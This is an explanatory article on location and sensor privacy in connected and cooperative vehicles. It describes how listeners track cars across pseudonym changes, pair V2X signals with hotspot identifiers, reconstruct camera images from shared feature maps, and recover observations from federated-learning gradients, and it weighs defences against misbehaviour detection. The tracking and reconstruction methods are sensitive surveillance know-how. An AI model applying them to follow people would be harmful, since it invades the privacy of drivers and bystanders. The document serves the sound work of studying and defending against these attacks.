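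A car that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and sends ten messages a second moves 1.5 m between messages, and a listener can predict its next position from its last position and speed. When the car changes the identifier in its messages, the new identifier appears almost exactly at the predicted spot. A car two seconds behind is 30 m away, so only one car fits the prediction. Heavy traffic does little to hide the change if the other cars keep their identifiers, because the listener sees only one disappear and one appear.

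Going silent during the change would help, because after five seconds the car has moved 75 m and may have turned off the road. But during that time it can't warn anyone of a collision, so many specialists advise against the method.

### How much of a trip a listener can follow

Escher and colleagues tested the European schedule on a simulated day of traffic in Luxembourg, with 214,315 cars. The attacker had listening posts with a range of 100 m at 50, 100 or 200 junctions. It learned typical travel times between posts, then matched each car that left one post with a car that later arrived at another under a different name. The table gives the share of these matches that were correct.

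| Listening posts | Cars heard at least once | Correct matches, using position and time | Correct matches, using size as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% | 5% | 51% |
| 100 | 91% | 8% | 59% |
| 200 | 96% | 12% | 71% |

Position and time alone were poor evidence for matching a car seen at two posts, because cars can take several routes between them and wait at traffic lights on the way. Adding length and width made the matching effective, because they never change. Of the 322,359 cars registered in Luxembourg, 99 had a unique combination of length and width.

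With 200 posts, the attacker followed 83 percent of the cars it heard from their first sighting to their last. This overstates how well it linked names, because about 41 percent of the cars it heard never changed names out of its hearing and so needed no matching between posts. It followed about 71 percent of the rest. The schedule split about 81 percent of journeys into at least three segments, short of its 95 percent target.

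A robotaxi passenger may be better hidden than a private driver because a fleet has many cars of the same size, and each carries different people during the day. But a listener near someone's home could still record a pickup there and try to follow the car to its destination.

Switching pseudonyms inside zones where messages are encrypted does not reliably stop an eavesdropper from tracking cars. When cars did this in *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020), an eavesdropper still linked about 73 percent of the pseudonyms off-peak and 62 percent at rush hour.

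Other radios on a car can also make it trackable. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Valgimigli and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, simulated 500 cars in Modena and an attacker with antennas at only three junctions, each with a range of 50 m. Many cars have a Wi-Fi hotspot that broadcasts a fixed identifier. As a car passes, its V2X and hotspot signals strengthen and weaken together, so the attacker can pair them and then recognise the hotspot at the next junction, even if the car has changed its pseudonym. At its best, the method scored twice as high as an earlier tracking method that used only V2X messages. The obvious remedy is to change the hotspot's identifier whenever the pseudonym changes.

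These results all come from simulation, but researchers have also tracked a real car. Two listening stations on the University of Twente campus in the Netherlands located a target vehicle nearly half the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Prove Connected Cars Can Be Tracked*. Jonathan Petit, who led the work, said off-the-shelf equipment was enough.

### Turning a feature map back into a picture

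Cars that use collaborative perception can share feature maps as well as their own positions. A feature map is a grid of numbers that must keep enough detail for another car to detect vehicles in it, and some of that detail can be turned back into an image.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, trained a network to do this on simulated driving data. A participating car has a copy of the encoder that produces the feature maps, so an attacker can collect pairs of camera images and feature maps from its own driving. It then trains a second network, R, to minimise:

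| R(B) − I | + 0.1 · L_content

Here I is the camera image, B is the feature map made from it, and L_content measures how much the two images differ in content. Once trained, R can estimate a neighbour's camera image from its feature map. The reconstructions showed the type and colour of nearby vehicles. Wang and colleagues warn that this could help criminals track police cars, for example.

Their defence adds a small hiding network that alters the feature map before the car sends it. They train this network against R and retrain the perception software to work with the altered maps.

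| Measure | Original feature map | After the hiding network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from realistic images (FID, higher is better for privacy) | 281.5 | 378.1 |
| Structural similarity to the true image (1 is identical) | 0.352 | 0.347 |
| Typical pixel error, as a share of the full brightness range | 21% | 23% |
| Accuracy of the shared road map | 57.29% | 57.28% |
| Processing time | 159 ms | 174 ms |

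The pixel errors are calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios that Wang and colleagues report. The defence barely reduced accuracy, but two of the three image measures hardly changed, largely because the reconstructions were rough to begin with. Wang and colleagues don't report training a new reconstruction network against the finished defence, as a determined attacker would.

A reconstruction this rough is unlikely to show a recognisable face, though the method was not tested on pedestrians. The receiver doesn't need a picture to know that a pedestrian is there, because the message is meant to share that fact. No hiding network can remove the pedestrian's position without making the cooperation useless. Someone who kept the messages could build a record of when people stood at a particular door.

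Sharing camera images or lidar points reveals more. In *Privacy-Aware Sharing of Raw Spatial Sensor Data for Cooperative Perception*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a ready-made vision model to work out the camera's position and direction in all 183 short image streams they tried, at about 0.09 seconds per frame. A pseudonym therefore does not hide the location of a car that shares such images. They also warn that this sharing could allow mass surveillance of pedestrians and number plates, and suggest blurring both.

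One proposal to protect the sender is for each car to redraw its data as if from a nearby false position. In simulation, with false positions about 12 m from the true ones, the receiver still matched the right car to a sender 75 percent of the time.

### Messages that training invents

Agents trained together may learn to disclose information that nobody planned to share. In Cui and colleagues' simulation, each message goes to every connected car within range, and some scenarios require cars to negotiate over conflicting plans. The reward depends only on whether the group completes its driving tasks. If announcing "I am turning left for the hospital" helped the cars avoid one another, the reward would not discourage it.

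Messages made of learned numbers are harder to read than English, but an eavesdropper who recorded many of them alongside the cars' later movements could train a network to translate the messages. English messages may be safer because a developer can inspect them and forbid some content.

### Learning together without sharing recordings

Federated learning keeps recordings on each car, but the model updates that cars upload can still contain what the cars observed.

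Let the first layer of a driving policy compute z = W·x + b, where x is the observation. For a single training example, the gradients for unit k of that layer are:

∂L/∂W(k, j) = d(k) · x(j) and ∂L/∂b(k) = d(k)

Here L is the training loss, x(j) is the j-th number in the observation, and d(k) measures how much unit k contributed to the error. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x(j) exactly. If x(j) is the distance to a pedestrian, and the two gradients are 0.24 and 0.02, the pedestrian was 12 m away. Repeating the division for every j recovers the whole observation. In a camera-based network whose first layer has this form, the observation would be the image.

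Uploads usually combine many examples, and the same division then gives a weighted average of the observations. An average over thousands of ordinary moments reveals little about any of them. But a near miss tends to produce large gradients and so gets more weight, and a unit that responds to only one example in the batch still reveals that example exactly. If the car takes many training steps before uploading, the calculation becomes approximate, and an attacker would have to search for observations that would produce a similar upload.

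Both groups are exposed here. The observation shows where the passengers' car was relative to the road, and also who was near it.

### What driving gives away

Anyone behind a car that moves into the left lane well before a junction can probably tell which way its passengers are going. *CAN-Trace Attack* (2025) describes how to recover a car's route from the messages on its internal network, so someone with access to the car's electronics may not need GPS data.

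*Mutual information* measures how much an action A reveals about a private fact S:

I(S; A) = Σ p(s, a) · log₂ [ p(s, a) / ( p(s) · p(a) ) ]

Here p(s, a) is the probability that the fact is s and the action is a, and the sum covers every combination. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to be going to a hospital on the left or an office on the right. If the car always changes lane early for the hospital and never for the office, the lane change reveals 1 bit and the observer knows the destination. If the car changes early on 90 percent of hospital trips and 10 percent of office trips, it reveals 0.53 bits, and the observer is right 90 percent of the time. If it changes early equally often for both, the mutual information is zero and the observer can only guess.

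The measure bounds the leak because no analysis of the actions, however clever, can extract information about S that they don't contain. For K equally likely possibilities, the observer's chance of error, e, must satisfy:

H(e) + e · log₂(K − 1) ≥ log₂ K − I(S; A)

H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If there are 16 possible destinations and 1 bit leaks, e is at least 0.51, so the observer names the right destination at most 49 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by guessing at random. The limit covers only the actions included in I. A destination stays the same throughout a trip, so ten actions that each reveal 0.1 bits could together reveal as much as 1 bit.

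### The price of hiding it

Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki (2023), in *adaPARL*, built this measure into the reward of a reinforcement learning agent. Below a threshold λ, the agent receives its normal reward, R. Above it, the reward becomes:

r = (1 − ζ) · R − ζ · I(S; A)

The weight ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much performance the agent gives up for privacy. The threshold adapts to each person, because regular habits are easier to infer.

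The tests of adaPARL used a simulated home thermostat and a virtual-reality classroom with 15 people. In the first, an eavesdropper tried to infer from the temperature settings which of four activities the resident was doing. In the second, the eavesdropper tried to infer which of eight mental states the student was in. Neither test involved driving. The baseline for comparison was replacing some of the actions at random.

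| Test | Defence | Eavesdropper correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | 86% | None |
| Thermostat | Half of actions random | 65% | Comfort often strayed by more than 1 point on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| Thermostat | adaPARL | 50% | Smaller loss of comfort |
| Classroom | Random actions | 60–65% | Quiz performance fell by 60% |
| Classroom | adaPARL | 44% | Quiz performance fell by 15% |

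adaPARL clearly beat random actions, but the 50 percent depends on the simple clustering method that the eavesdropper used. The thermostat still leaked about 1 bit. If the four activities were equally likely, the inequality above would allow a better eavesdropper to be right up to 81 percent of the time.

The trade is worse for a car because drivers and pedestrians rely on predicting its movements, whereas a colder room is only a nuisance. Indicator lights exist to show where a car is about to go, and it can't hide its destination forever because it has to arrive. It makes more sense to apply the penalty to the messages between cars, replacing A in the formula with the message. Training would then discourage a car from mentioning the hospital when "turning left" was enough.

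### Why privacy makes lies harder to catch

The simplest protection is to send less data. If cars had not sent their length and width, the Luxembourg attacker's share of correct matches would have fallen from 71 percent to 12. But a receiver can use the claimed size to check whether a message fits the vehicle its own sensors detect. Rounding sizes up to the nearest half metre would be a reasonable compromise, because more cars would share each size and receivers would still leave enough room.

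Sending a list of objects instead of a feature map would also hide colours and other visual detail, but false vehicles are easier to add to such a list.

Adding enough random noise to hide a car among its neighbours would also make its messages useless for avoiding collisions, because the noise would have to be comparable to the gaps between cars, often tens of metres. Noise of half a metre might be tolerable, but the attack that shifts a vehicle by half a metre in each of three frames would then look like ordinary noise. Differential privacy can calibrate the noise, but its guarantee weakens with every message. At ε = 0.1 per message, ten messages a second add up to ε = 600 in ten minutes by the simplest accounting.

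Liu and colleagues propose that cars report false positions, but an honest car would then claim to be 12 m from where its neighbours detect it, as a forger might.

Encryption can hide individual cars' contributions while letting the group combine them. *Sarus* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each participant divides the scene into a grid and describes the objects in each cell by seven sums, including confidence, position multiplied by confidence, and the square of position multiplied by confidence. The server adds the encrypted sums, and an authorised participant decrypts only the totals. Dividing the total of position multiplied by confidence by the total confidence gives the combined position.

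A receiver that has only totals cannot compute a median. In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, the total of the five reports gives the mean of 52 m, but the median of 40 m requires the separate reports. With a total of the squares as well, the receiver could compute the standard deviation of 24 m and would know that something was wrong, but not which car to distrust. Sarus adds only reports from the same grid cell, which limits how far one lie can shift the average, but the receiver could still accept a false vehicle in an empty cell.

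Hasan and Vassilev assume that a separate check has already admitted the participants and their data, and they exclude attackers who break the protocol. Their scheme also leaks information despite its encryption. As published, each encrypted entry carries a readable confidence total and a readable label giving the object's type and grid cell, so the server can tell that a particular participant detected a pedestrian in a particular cell. If only two participants contribute, either one that has the decrypted totals can subtract its own figures to get the other's. However, the readable labels would let the server check how many participants reported each object.

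The group tests that Yu and colleagues use to find compromised cars are also impossible if the receiver gets only the sum. Encrypted federated learning has the same weakness, because the server can't inspect each car's upload to reject poisoned ones.

A receiver that lowers its trust in a sender after each lie has to start again when the sender changes its pseudonym. A car may also hold several valid pseudonyms at once, because it can't always connect to the authority that issues them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof of Distinct Identity* (2024) explains that a compromised car can use them simultaneously to pose as several vehicles, which would defeat a vote. The paper proposes a cryptographic proof that shows a sender is distinct from the cars around it without revealing which car it is. This would prevent a car from voting more than once, but the car could still lie under a single pseudonym.

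*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) instead describes a system in which each car signs its trajectory with its own key, roadside units verify it, and the system reports impostors to the authority that issued the pseudonyms. This catches more than a proof of distinctness could, but it collects the record of movements that pseudonyms are meant to hide.

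A better approach is to check what a message says instead of who sent it. In *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations*, Tsukada, Arii and colleagues (2021) compared cars' position messages with what other vehicles had observed. In realistic simulated traffic, the share of honest messages wrongly rejected fell by about 15 percentage points, with no loss in the share of attacks caught. This method gives drivers more privacy, but it gives bystanders less because cars must share what they observe around them.
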